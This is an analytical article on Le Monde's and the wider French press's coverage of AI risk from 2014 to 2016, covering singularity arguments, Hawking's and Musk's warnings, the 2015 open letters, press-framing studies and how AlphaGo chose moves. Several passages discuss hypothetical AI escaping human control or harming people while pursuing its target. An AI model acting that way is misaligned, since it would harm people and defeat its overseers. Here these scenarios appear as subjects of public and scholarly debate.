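# Le Monde's coverage of AI and the singularity debate, 2014 to 2016

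## The singularity idea and Le Monde before 2014

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer predict or control events. Between 2014 and 2016, the idea became publicly debated in France. In those years, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned of danger from artificial intelligence (AI), and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published two open letters on the subject. AlphaGo, a program from Google's company DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. The coverage in Le Monde, a leading French daily, is one record of how the debate reached general readers.

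This account draws on academic studies of the press, press reviews (other organisations' digests of newspaper coverage), official documents, and texts published by the people concerned. It does not draw on Le Monde's archive. Its information about the paper's articles comes from people who read them and wrote about them.

### A machine that designs a better machine

The argument for a singularity starts with a machine that is better than its human engineers at designing machines. That machine can design a successor that is even better at design, and each successor can do the same without human ideas.

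Whether this repetition leads to runaway improvement depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then last two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. Their total never reaches four years, so in theory an unlimited number of improvements could fit into that time. If each round takes longer than the last because the easy improvements have already been made, the machines may still get better, but the change need not be so abrupt. Opinions Libres' *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité* (2015), a long post on a French technology blog, raises a similar doubt: technical or economic limits sometimes slow the exponential curves on which the forecasts depend.

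On this argument, humans lose control because they no longer understand the later machines well enough to foresee what they will do. But unpredictability alone does not make a machine uncontrollable. A chess player cannot foresee the moves of a stronger program but can still switch it off. The argument works only if the machines are also in charge of something that matters or are hard to stop.

*Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l’éternité) !* (Alexandre Lacroix, 2014), a report from California for the French monthly Philosophie magazine, traces the idea of the singularity to a paper given at a NASA symposium in 1993 by Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. The name is an analogy with black holes, which physicists call gravitational singularities and near which the ordinary laws of physics break down. Vinge expected the laws of human history to break down in the same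 way once technology had produced something more powerful than human intelligence, which he thought would happen before 2030. Computers might become more intelligent than their makers, or a network of computers might "wake up". People might also wire their bodies to computers or alter the biology of their own brains. In each case, the new entity would be the last machine that humans invented, since it would create all the later ones. It would also make the decisions that regulate the world's flows of money, goods and transport.

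Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley whom Lacroix visited, worried about what a machine in that position might do with its power. He had argued in a 2008 article that societies would use AI to optimise much of what they do, and that not every optimisation is friendly to people. An economy without old or disabled people, for example, might score better on macroeconomic measures. A machine could therefore do terrible harm without malice, just by pursuing its target. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine act, in every period, on what the people of that period think good. Lacroix asked what would happen in a totalitarian state where a consensus had formed around genocide. Yudkowsky did not answer directly, and said only that the coming decades would change far more than Lacroix realised.

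Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and inventor, brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Google hired him as a director of engineering in 2012. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into four epochs so far: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, and technology. He expects a fifth to begin around 2045, in which technology and human intelligence merge. People would become part biological and part computer, and could escape death by copying their minds onto machines and making regular backups. Lacroix finds the scheme strongly human-centred and providential, and it does present the history of the universe as leading up to humans. It is also much more optimistic than a scenario in which humans simply lose control, because they join the new intelligence instead of being left behind.

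Forecasts of the singularity vary. Opinions Libres puts it in the 2030s or 2040s, and Neil Jacobstein, of the Singularity University that Kurzweil founded in California, told Lacroix in 2014 that machines would match human intelligence within fifteen years, probably fewer. As a reason for caution about such dates, Jacobstein noted that two founders of AI research, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The idea's origin is also uncertain. Opinions Libres dates it to the 1930s, without giving a source, and dates its rise to about twenty years before 2015, which fits Vinge's paper.

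### Superintelligence and transhumanism

French writing on the singularity often confuses it with two related ideas. One is superintelligence, a level of machine intelligence far above human ability in nearly every field, whereas the singularity is an event. Human engineers might reach superintelligence over decades of ordinary work, with no runaway at any stage. Opinions Libres nonetheless cites *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, alongside Kurzweil as a statement of the singularity thesis.

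Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. Opinions Libres describes it as a companion to the singularity that would combine computing with biology to treat cancers and genetic diseases, replace lost organs with bionic ones, and eventually give people bodies and minds with more than human capacities. Someone can want all of that and think self-improving machines are a fantasy, or expect such machines and dread them. Kurzweil wants the enhancements and expects the machines, which partly explains why journalists treat the two ideas together. Lacroix's article is mainly about immortality.

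Transhumanism, though associated with California, also has an older French history. Alexandre Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, notes that the word was already in use at a meeting of intellectuals at Pontigny, in Burgundy, in May 1939.

### Le Monde and the governing machine

Le Monde is a general newspaper whose Pixels section covers digital technology and culture. It was writing about thinking machines long before it had such a section. On 28 December 1948 it printed, on page 3, an article by Dominique Dubarle on "a new science", cybernetics, with the words "towards the governing machine" in its title. Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican priest and philosopher trained in mathematical logic. He later became dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique de Paris, according to *DUBARLE Dominique*, an author page from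 Futuribles, a French publisher on the study of the future.

Cybernetics was the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His book on it came out on 22 October 1948, only in English. Mathieu Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that Time magazine covered it just one day before Le Monde did. Le Monde covered it so soon because a Paris publisher, Hermann, had commissioned the book and published it jointly with the American edition.

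Dubarle began with the calculating machines that American engineers had built over the previous decade. They filled more than a hundred square metres and performed millions of elementary operations very quickly, and he expected faster and cheaper ones soon. He grouped them with reading machines for the blind, machines for sorting information, devices that predicted the path of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, machines to run services such as postal cheque accounts, and machines to play chess. In his view, all of them gathered and processed information to reach a decision or a piece of knowledge. He thought they already clearly surpassed the human brain's organic powers, and that their arrival probably mattered more than the atomic bomb.

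The last third of the article turned to politics. If a machine had good data on production and markets, a model of how people react on average, and John von Neumann's new mathematics of games, it could compare the likely results of different policies. It might then make up for the failings of politicians, "for good or for ill, who knows?" Dubarle wrote that the state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one able to coordinate them all. It could make everyone else choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperating with its plan, without violence, simply by playing better. He called Hobbes's Leviathan a pleasant joke by comparison, and wrote that the masses would enjoy a statistical happiness while any clear-sighted person would find the world worse than hell.

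None of the machines that Triclot describes from the article designs its own successor, so Dubarle had not arrived at the idea of the singularity. Like Vinge, he ended with a machine that regulates the affairs of the whole world, but he gave a different reason for the loss of human control. Vinge's humans lose control because they can no longer follow what the machines are doing. In Dubarle's account, citizens lose it because the state's machine is always right and nobody can safely ignore it.

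The article was half right as a forecast of the computer. When Dubarle wrote it, almost no computers existed, and there were none in France. Triclot credits him with seeing that the new machines would process information and not merely calculate. But Dubarle missed the concept of the universal machine, a single device that can do any of these jobs given the right program, and imagined something closer to a giant office tabulating machine. Triclot connects this to the French engineering of the day. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, modelled his calculator on an office of human clerks, with no large memory and no stored program. The project failed and ended in 1952.

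Dubarle himself soon tempered his view, writing in the review *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for a scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

Moatti compares Dubarle's 1948 article with a more recent warning by the philosopher Cynthia Fleury. On 31 March 2014 she told the Catholic daily La Croix of an emerging dogma, "probabilism", in which probability becomes the only respectable basis for a decision. Dubarle had written that probabilistic thinking would replace the exact schemes of determinism. Moatti grants that the period and context differ but finds the likeness striking, and concludes that similar arguments about machines recur even when the machines are new.

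The likeness is real but limited to a shared remark about probability. Moatti also calls Dubarle's tone less alarmist than Fleury's, which is hard to reconcile with Triclot's reading. Triclot finds fascination mixed with dread in Dubarle's article, and a "radical dystopia". The passages he quotes from the end of the article support him. Moatti mentions Dubarle only in passing, at the start of an essay on later decades, and may have been thinking of the calmer, explanatory part.

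In 1967 the sociologist Henri Lefebvre described the "cybernanthrope", a human being who admires machines, regrets human weakness and lives by outside norms. The same year Raoul Vaneigem, a writer in the radical Situationist movement, called the engineers and planners who promoted cybernetics "guard dogs of the future". One of his targets was Louis Armand, a former head of the French railways, who thought that better organisation and information would spare politicians useless debate. Moatti compares this dispute over cybernetics to the present ones over big data and transhumanism, but he thinks today's critics are weaker. He adds that the enthusiasts, once well-known but isolated forecasters, now work inside companies such as Google, giving Kurzweil as an example.

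### Election results by software

Maëlle Lafond's master's thesis in journalism, *Les robots-journalistes entre mythes et réalité* (2018), lists an article on "the era of robot journalists" that Yves Eudes wrote for Le Monde in March 2010. In March 2015, the paper itself used software from the French company Syllabs to write up election results for each commune, the smallest unit of French local government.

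The elections of 22 and 29 March 2015 were for departmental councils (Préfecture d'Ille-et-Vilaine, 2015). Polytechnique Insights' *AI and the media* mistakenly calls them regional elections, which took place in December. The mistake is understandable, since Syllabs worked for other media on the regional vote. The texts covered almost the whole country, except Paris and the Lyon metropolis, which did not vote in March.

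Lafond and Polytechnique Insights both give 36,000 texts. The Jakarta Post's *Robo journalism gains traction in shifting media landscape* (2019) reports 150,000 web pages for 36,000 municipalities. The two counts need not conflict, since a text is not the same as a web page, but the sources do not explain the difference.

Claude de Loupy, co-founder of Syllabs, described the work to Lafond. He had been offering partnerships to French media for years, and they usually replied that the idea was interesting but would cause trouble in the newsroom. Then Le Monde approached him. Luc Bronner, later head of the paper's newsrooms, dictated what the texts could contain, including their vocabulary, order of information and syntax. Syllabs normally varies the wording from text to text, because search engines penalise duplicate pages and readers tire of formulaic text. Bronner kept the variation small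 because a mistake about an election would have been damaging. The paper collected the data from the Interior Ministry and published the texts as the results arrived on election night. Lafond reports that they contained no errors, but the main source is de Loupy, whose company supplied the texts, and Bronner did not respond to interview requests.

Polytechnique Insights classifies this software as generative AI, alongside ChatGPT. It was a set of rules that people had written for one task, and like the office tabulators of 1948, it could not have designed a better version of itself.

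## The warnings of 2014 and the open letters of 2015

In the year before Le Monde used software to write up election results, several famous people warned of machines that could improve themselves, which that software could not do. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking published a joint article on the dangers of AI with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In August, Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than atom bombs. Fondation Télécom's *Intelligences Artificielles*, a French report from June 2016, traces Musk's alarm to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Musk feared that a superior machine without goodwill towards humanity might emerge within a few years, and that it might already be too late to stop it.

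Musk returned to the subject twice in October. At a Vanity Fair conference, he said that nobody realised how far and how quickly AI had advanced. Later that month, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably the greatest threat to human existence. He also suggested some supervision of AI, perhaps national and international, "just to make sure that we don't do anything stupid". Gènéthique (2014), a French press review on bioethics, took these remarks from the technology site Numerama.

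Hawking gave his best-known warning to the BBC on 2 December 2014, when an interviewer asked about his new speech system, which learned how he thought and suggested his next words. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he found such simple forms of AI very useful but feared a machine that could match or surpass humans. He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, superseding humans, who evolve too slowly to compete.

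These three sentences summarize the argument for the singularity, but they leave gaps. Hawking gave no reason to expect each redesign to come faster than the last. Humans also adapt by building tools and making rules, which they do much faster than they evolve. A machine that improves faster than people will supersede them only if it competes with them for something.

Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot, told the BBC that humans would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". He expected full AI within a few decades. He did not claim to know whether it would help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them, but he was betting that it would help.

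Gènéthique's *Hawking* (2014) cites Sciences et Avenir, Sud Ouest and L'Express as its sources for the interview. It does not mention Le Monde, and none of the press studies discussed below describes how that newspaper covered Hawking's remarks.

### Replies to Hawking

Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, asked other researchers for their views that week. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) reports that they were divided. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, said she had been making Hawking's point for years. She thought machines were outstripping people at more and more tasks, and that people would eventually delegate responsibility for human life to them. Her version doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself, so it is closer to Dubarle's governing machine of 1948 than to the singularity. Bostrom saw no immediate threat, because people still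 clearly controlled military drones, driverless cars and factory robots. But he expected machine intelligence to overtake biological intelligence eventually, with significant existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival.

Some of the doubts were about when full AI would arrive. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought it was many decades away because robots lacked the common sense to cope with noisy, messy places. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong had written that people had repeatedly forecast AI within 15 to 25 years since 1956, and that none of the forecasts had come true. Hawking had not given a date, so a long wait does not refute his warning, although it makes the matter less urgent. Armstrong evidently did not think the failed forecasts justified ignoring the problem, since he signed the January 2015 letter a month later.

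Others doubted the argument itself. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and unsupported by data. Mathieu Lafourcade, who worked on AI and language at Montpellier, found it "a little apocalyptic". He pointed out that chess programs already outplayed people without being more intelligent than them.

Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, came closest to addressing the step that Hawking had skipped. He said that evolution has given humans a motivation to survive, which would be very difficult to build into a machine. Without it, a machine might have no reason to compete with anyone. But the danger Yudkowsky had described to Lacroix, that a machine could do harm just by pursuing its target, does not depend on a will to survive.

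Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expressed concern about AI on Reddit in January 2015. Gènéthique (2015) quotes him as worried by its rapid progress. The review, which dates from mid-March, places his remarks in the previous week, several weeks too late. It also groups Gates with Musk and Hawking in a single story, drawn from the weekly Valeurs Actuelles and from Sciences et Avenir. Later research groups the three men together as well.

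### The January 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, which Musk attended. Galef (2015) announced the resulting letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. (The institute's web page for the letter is now dated 28 October 2015, which cannot be its release date.) According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a $10 million gift on 15 January to fund the kind of research the letter called for.

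*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a mild letter. Its signatories noted steady progress in speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles and translation, and expected the commercial value of such systems to attract more investment. They thought the benefits could be huge and might include an end to disease and poverty. They asked for more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They wanted economists, lawyers and philosophers to take part as well as computer scientists, and attached a document with examples of work that could begin at once. They did not ask for a ban, a pause or a law, and did not mention extinction or the singularity in the letter itself.

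Most of the first signatories worked in AI, including Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the French head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Musk was the 37th name, and Hawking came further down. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 paper had launched the idea of the singularity, signed too, as did Yudkowsky and Neil Jacobstein. The letter had over 70 signatories on the first day, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and over 8,600 by June 2016.

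The Fondation Télécom report offers French engineers a fair summary of the letter, describing it as an appeal by researchers to their colleagues to look beyond raw performance. Yet even this report turns in the next paragraph to Musk and his fear of a superior machine. It adds that some researchers met after a major conference at the end of 2014 to discuss how such statements might affect their work.

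### The July 2015 letter

The institute published another open letter in late July, during an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. It was about autonomous weapons, which the signatories defined as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition included armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones for which a human pilot makes every targeting decision.

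The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within years and cheap to mass-produce, since they don't need the rare and expensive materials that nuclear weapons do. If one major military power went ahead, the others would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and eventually terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories granted that machines could spare the lives of the owner's soldiers, but warned that this would make wars easier to start. They added that AI researchers, like the chemists who had supported the ban on chemical weapons, did not want others to tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

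In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories within days. The institute later reported 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers.

Gènéthique's *Openletter from experts protesting against autonomous weapon systems* (2015) provides direct evidence of Le Monde's coverage of this letter, since its only cited source is an article by Morgane Tual in Le Monde of 28 July 2015. The press review correctly describes the letter as a call to ban autonomous weapons, quotes the passages on the arms race and the black market, and reports the researchers' fear of a backlash. It adds that a United Nations meeting had discussed a ban in April, and that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had argued for a moratorium for over two years. It also notes that Musk and Hawking had already voiced concern about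 AI, and describes the institute as working on the risks of human-level AI and on threats to humanity's existence. A reader would therefore have read about autonomous weapons alongside the older fear of superior machines.

The review distorts one point. In it, the signatories refer to the idea that machines would limit the number of victims "on either side", but they had written only of fewer casualties for the owner of the weapons. Their worry that wars would become easier to start depends on that difference. It is unclear whether the error came from Tual's article, Gènéthique's summary or the English translation.

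### How two letters became one

The same institute published both letters in the same year, and Hawking, Musk, Russell, Tallinn and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both. Journalists had already tied Hawking and Musk to warnings about runaway machines, so it was easy to read the same warning into anything they signed. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* introduced the January 2015 letter as a response to concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a much stronger phrase than the letter's own "potential pitfalls".

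Researchers have also confused the letters. Crépel's *Robots vs algorithms*, the English abstract of a study from the Paris university Sciences Po, refers to a 2015 letter by Musk, Hawking, Wozniak and Noam Chomsky about the existential risks of AI. Chomsky signed the July 2015 letter, as Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban On AI* confirms, but that letter was about weapons in human hands. Neither of the 2015 letters discusses existential risks.

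### Nine newspapers, 2012 to 2022

The mix-up affects the main study of French coverage in these years, *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* (2025), by Panos Tsimpoukis, a doctoral candidate at the University of Toulouse. He searched for the phrases "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning" and collected 13,795 articles that nine national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022. Le Monde published 2,113 of them, about 15%, while two business dailies, Les Échos and La Tribune, together published half. For comparison, he gathered about 3.6 million posts from Twitter (now X) and 63,213 from Facebook.

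Tsimpoukis studied how the press framed AI. A frame is the angle from which a news text presents an issue, which makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. He looked for frames with Reinert's descending hierarchical classification, a statistical method in which a program cuts the articles into short passages and records which words occur together. The program then divides the passages into classes whose vocabularies differ as much as possible, and divides those classes again. If "Hawking", "letter" and "humanity" kept appearing in the same passages, for example, the program would tend to put those passages in one class. Tsimpoukis treated each class as a frame and tested whether it was unusually common in any year.

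The method finds topics more reliably than the angles articles take on them. An article in favour of armed robots and one against them share most of their words, so they could easily end up in the same class. Someone still has to read the passages in a class to know what it means.

Tsimpoukis calls 2015 a pivotal moment. Classes about experts' warnings became statistically overrepresented in the French press that year, and he connects the change with an open letter that drew many articles. He describes it as a letter on the risks of autonomous weapons, signed by over a hundred well-known people, including Hawking, Gates and Musk.

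He correctly describes the subject of the July 2015 letter, which is the one he cites, but he is almost certainly wrong to include Gates among its signatories. Gates's name is missing from the early signatories that AI Magazine printed with the January 2015 letter, from the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute lists for it, and from the notable signatories of the July 2015 letter. The complete lists run to thousands of names, but the institute is very unlikely to have left someone so famous off its short ones. Most likely, Gates's remarks on Reddit, which newspapers reported alongside remarks by Hawking and Musk, were mistakenly associated with the letter.

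The finding that warnings rose in 2015 still holds, but the mistake weakens the explanation for the rise. Gates's remarks and both letters date from that year, so a comparison by year cannot separate their effects. The events of January may have contributed as much to the rise as the July letter.

The study's frames for 2012 to 2015 also pool all nine newspapers, so they cannot show whether the warnings were prominent in Le Monde or mostly in other papers. Tsimpoukis divided the articles into three periods, 2012–2015, 2016–2019 and 2020–2022, and classified each separately, so comparing frames from before and after the end of 2015 means comparing two different sets of classes. AlphaGo's match in March 2016 falls in the same period as the French government's AI strategy of 2018, when coverage was much heavier.

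In the second period, attention moved to government and business. Frames about official announcements, conferences and money for start-ups made up 22.55% of the press material, and frames about the world economy and the American and Chinese technology giants made up 18%. Tsimpoukis also mapped which people and organisations the articles named together. The four dominant groups were technology companies, French and European politicians, car makers, and defence and aerospace firms. The exception was a small group around the communist newspaper L'Humanité, a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. On Facebook, by contrast, he found an apocalypse frame from 2016 onwards, in which AI appeared beside zombies and nuclear war. It made up 5.23% of the material, mostly on pages about mysticism and literature.

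He concludes that big companies and governments put AI on the French agenda. The evidence for this is good for 2018 but weaker for the rise in 2015, which by his own account followed a researchers' letter that a non-profit had organised. Some signatories ran technology companies, but they were asking for a ban rather than launching a product.

Evidence specific to Le Monde appears only later. Tsimpoukis quotes a 2018 Le Monde article by Grégoire Allix about French cities buying surveillance systems. A comparison of vocabularies for 2020 to 2022 groups the paper with Libération, La Croix and L'Humanité, which wrote more about facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while Les Échos, La Tribune and Le Figaro wrote more about the economy and innovation.

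### Prophecy and criticism

In *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) offer a way to tell warnings like Hawking's from complaints like those in Allix's article. They collected 29,342 articles on AI and algorithms published by 47 American and British news sources from 2015 to 2019. They labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and used them to train software to find articles critical of the technology. The software picked out 2,091 articles, or 7.1%. For instance, "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not.

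A map of the words in these articles divides into two halves of roughly equal size. In the "robots" half, the machines are autonomous and the victim is humanity. Typical verbs are "destroy", "enslave" and "replace", the dates are usually vague and distant, such as the next 50 years, and Musk is the dominant person. In the "algorithms" half, the machines are search engines, news feeds and facial recognition. The harms are bias, censorship and surveillance, they affect particular groups such as children, women or black defendants, and they are happening this week or happened last month. Crépel and Cardon call the robot articles prophecy and the algorithm articles criticism. They argue that prophecy escapes politics because no one can be blamed for a threat at an unknown date, while criticism identifies someone to regulate.

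Hawking's BBC interview closely fits Crépel and Cardon's description of prophecy. The July 2015 letter does not, although the map places killer robots on the prophetic side. Its signatories gave a timescale of years, named the likely buyers, pointed to existing treaties and asked governments for a new one. Crépel and Cardon write that prophecy offers no path to diplomacy, but the letter's purpose was diplomatic. Their distinction may still describe how newspapers presented the letter. In 2017 the British tabloid Daily Star reported a similar appeal as an attempt to prevent "apocalyptic war".

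Their colleagues Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel (2024) found a comparable split in France. *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts* sorts a decade of French press coverage into four kinds of story. "Abstract critiques" discuss what AI will do to civilisation or democracy and mention few French people or places. "Global promises" celebrate the feats of large laboratories. The other two kinds cover systems already in use. One promotes products, such as a medical device from a French start-up, and the other denounces harms, as in the dispute over Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. Autonomous weapons drew as much criticism in France as in the English-language press, but driverless cars and medical uses had a more favourable reception.

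The underlying figures appear in Crépel's *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (2023). Of 45,608 articles from 281 French sources between 2011 and 2021, software classed 8,900 as promising, 4,261 as critical, and the rest as neutral. The count of critical articles is uncertain because, in a hand check of 200 articles, apparently only 47% of those the software marked as critical really were, although it was right 79% of the time overall. Like Tsimpoukis's frames, the figures combine many newspapers and do not isolate Le Monde.

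Together, these studies suggest that French newspapers took up warnings about distant risks first and criticism of systems already in use later. Tsimpoukis finds the warnings in 2015 and dates sustained criticism to the end of the decade, around a trial of facial recognition at the Nice carnival in 2019. In the American and British press, complaints about web algorithms were steady from 2015. But part of the French delay may come from Tsimpoukis's search terms. The Sciences Po researchers searched for "algorithm" in both languages, and he did not. His collection would miss a 2015 article about an unfair algorithm unless it also contained "artificial intelligence" or "deep learning".

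## AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 were mostly about machines that nobody had built yet. In March 2016 newspapers had an actual result to argue over, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best go players. Most researchers had expected humans to dominate the game for about ten more years.

### The two matches

Go is a Chinese game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture stones.

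AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, a French player and three-time European champion. They played five games behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015, and AlphaGo won them all. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, alongside a paper in Nature. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, but Fan ranked only about 600th in the world. Just before AlphaGo played Lee, the French researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud reported in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* that experts thought a stronger player would have beaten the October version comfortably. DeepMind's engineers agreed, but said they had made the program much stronger since.

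The second opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, who held 9 dan, the highest professional rank. At first he expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. By the eve of the match he was less sure, according to *Game over?*, an AFP report by Le Roux and Mollard (2016). DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2016), kept a log of the games in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo settled the match by winning the first three games in Seoul, on 9, 10 and 12 March. Lee won the fourth on 13 March and lost the fifth on 15 March, making the final score 4–1 to AlphaGo.

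Two moves became famous. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 struck nearly all the commentators as one no human would play, and DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying, and he lost the game. Sarah Dean of Cornell recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities but called it creative after this move. In the fourth game, Lee played an equally improbable move, number 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. The program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only eight moves later.

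### Why go was harder than chess

The usual explanation for why computers mastered go later than chess is that go has far more possible sequences of moves. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) gives about 35⁸⁰ (roughly 10¹²⁴) for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ (roughly 10³⁶⁰) for go. But chess is also too large for any computer to search to the end, and a program had still beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

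Chess programs can play well without searching to the end of the game. They look some moves ahead and score the resulting position. Counting the pieces gives a decent first estimate, since a player who is a queen up is usually winning. In go, the stones are all alike, and whether a group survives may depend on moves far in the future. Cazenave and Knippel, in *Un programme de go a battu un joueur professionnel*, single out the lack of an efficient way to judge a go position. They note that go programs were very weak until the 2000s even on a small board of 9 by 9 lines, which supports their explanation because that board has far fewer possibilities.

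Programmers first got around the problem by having the program play a position out many times, with largely random moves, instead of judging it. If the program wins 600 of 1,000 such games, it scores the position at 0.6. From 2006, programmers combined this "Monte Carlo" method with a search that spends more time on moves that have done well so far. French researchers, including Teytaud's team and Rémi Coulom in Lille, were prominent in this work. Their programs won games against professionals between 2007 and 2013, but only on the small board or with a handicap. Professionals still thought they would stay ahead for another ten or twenty years.

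### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo search and added two neural networks, which are programs with many numerical settings that are adjusted during training. One gives each possible move a probability, and the other estimates who is winning. Both have 13 layers and process the board much as image-recognition software processes a picture.

Cazenave and Knippel described the three stages of training. In the first, the move network learned to predict strong human players' moves in 30 million positions from an internet go server. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier method. Next, the network played against different versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in 80% of their games. In the last stage, DeepMind trained the second network on 30 million positions from self-play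 games to predict the winner from the position alone.

During a real game, AlphaGo repeated a cycle of four steps thousands of times before each move. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the steps as selecting, expanding, evaluating and backing up.

AlphaGo first follows a promising line of play from the current position. At each turn along the line it takes the move with the highest value of

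average result so far + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

where P is the probability from the move network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is the same for every move in that position. The second term is a bonus for moves that look natural but have had little attention. It shrinks with each try, so a move that keeps producing poor results soon loses its place to another.

When the line reaches a position that the search has not yet explored, AlphaGo adds the possible next moves, with their probabilities, to its tree. The second network then estimates the chance of winning, and a faster, cruder program plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo gives the two results equal weight, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). If the network puts the chance of winning at 0.6 and the played-out game ends in a loss, which counts as 0, the position scores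 0.3. AlphaGo includes this score in the average for every move on the line that led there. When its time is up, it plays the move that has done best.

The first network reduces the number of moves the search considers, and the second reduces how far ahead it must look. Silver and Hassabis (2016) say in *AlphaGo*, their announcement of the Fan Hui result, that the chess computer Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

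AlphaGo's search used the original move network from the first stage, which had only imitated people, even though the self-trained version could beat it. A search needs alternatives to compare, and *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) suggests that humans choose a wider range of promising moves, while self-play narrows a network to a single favourite. The self-trained network still produced the games from which the second network learned.

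The formula may also explain Lee's win. Other things being equal, a move with a probability of 40% keeps a bigger bonus than an untried move at 1 in 10,000 until the search has tried the likelier move about 4,000 times. AlphaGo may have spent little effort on replies to move 78 because its network gave that move such a low probability. But AlphaGo found move 37, which its network had rated just as unlikely, so a low probability only delays the search from exploring a move. Given enough simulations, good results can outweigh the low probability.

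### The press review of 15 March 2016

Gènéthique (2016) published a summary of the French coverage on the day of the last game. It cited two articles from that day, one from Le Monde and one by Benoît Georges from the business daily Les Échos. The summary doesn't show which paper each statement came from, and its quotations don't name the speakers, who might be journalists or researchers they interviewed. The summary is weaker evidence about Le Monde than Gènéthique's item on the July 2015 letter, whose only source was Le Monde.

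According to the review, the win "will not really change things fundamentally" for the discipline, because AlphaGo combined existing techniques. The main effect would be to make the public more aware of recent progress. Computers might be better than people, but only at the tasks people had designed them for. Getting better at reaching its objectives does not enable a machine to set its own, and the danger to humanity "still lies in the realm of science fiction". The review ended with the question of whether to share the alarm of Hawking, Musk and Gates. It gave no direct answer, but the preceding lines had largely implied that the answer was no.

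The prediction about public awareness came true, but the awareness came with fear. A later article from the Future of Life Institute cites news reports that many South Koreans feared AI more after the match, and a British Science Association survey in which 36% of the public feared that AI would destroy humanity.

### A victory for computer scientists

The computer scientists Serge Abiteboul and Tristan Cazenave (2016) wrote about the match in *Go : une belle victoire... des informaticiens !*, in the April issue of 1024, the bulletin of the French computing society. Cazenave had worked on computer go for years and had co-written the earlier explanation of the Fan Hui match. The title credits the "fine victory" to computer scientists, and the article calls Lee's defeat a victory for humanity because people had done the research and written the software that won.

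Le Monde's coverage was also generous to Lee. It pointed out that beating one man had taken brilliant researchers, engineers, go players and very powerful hardware, and that he had still won a game while "quite alone" against Google's money and processors. It gave translation as an example of AI's limits, saying that software was improving all the time but was still far from the best human translators, let alone Baudelaire translating Edgar Allan Poe.

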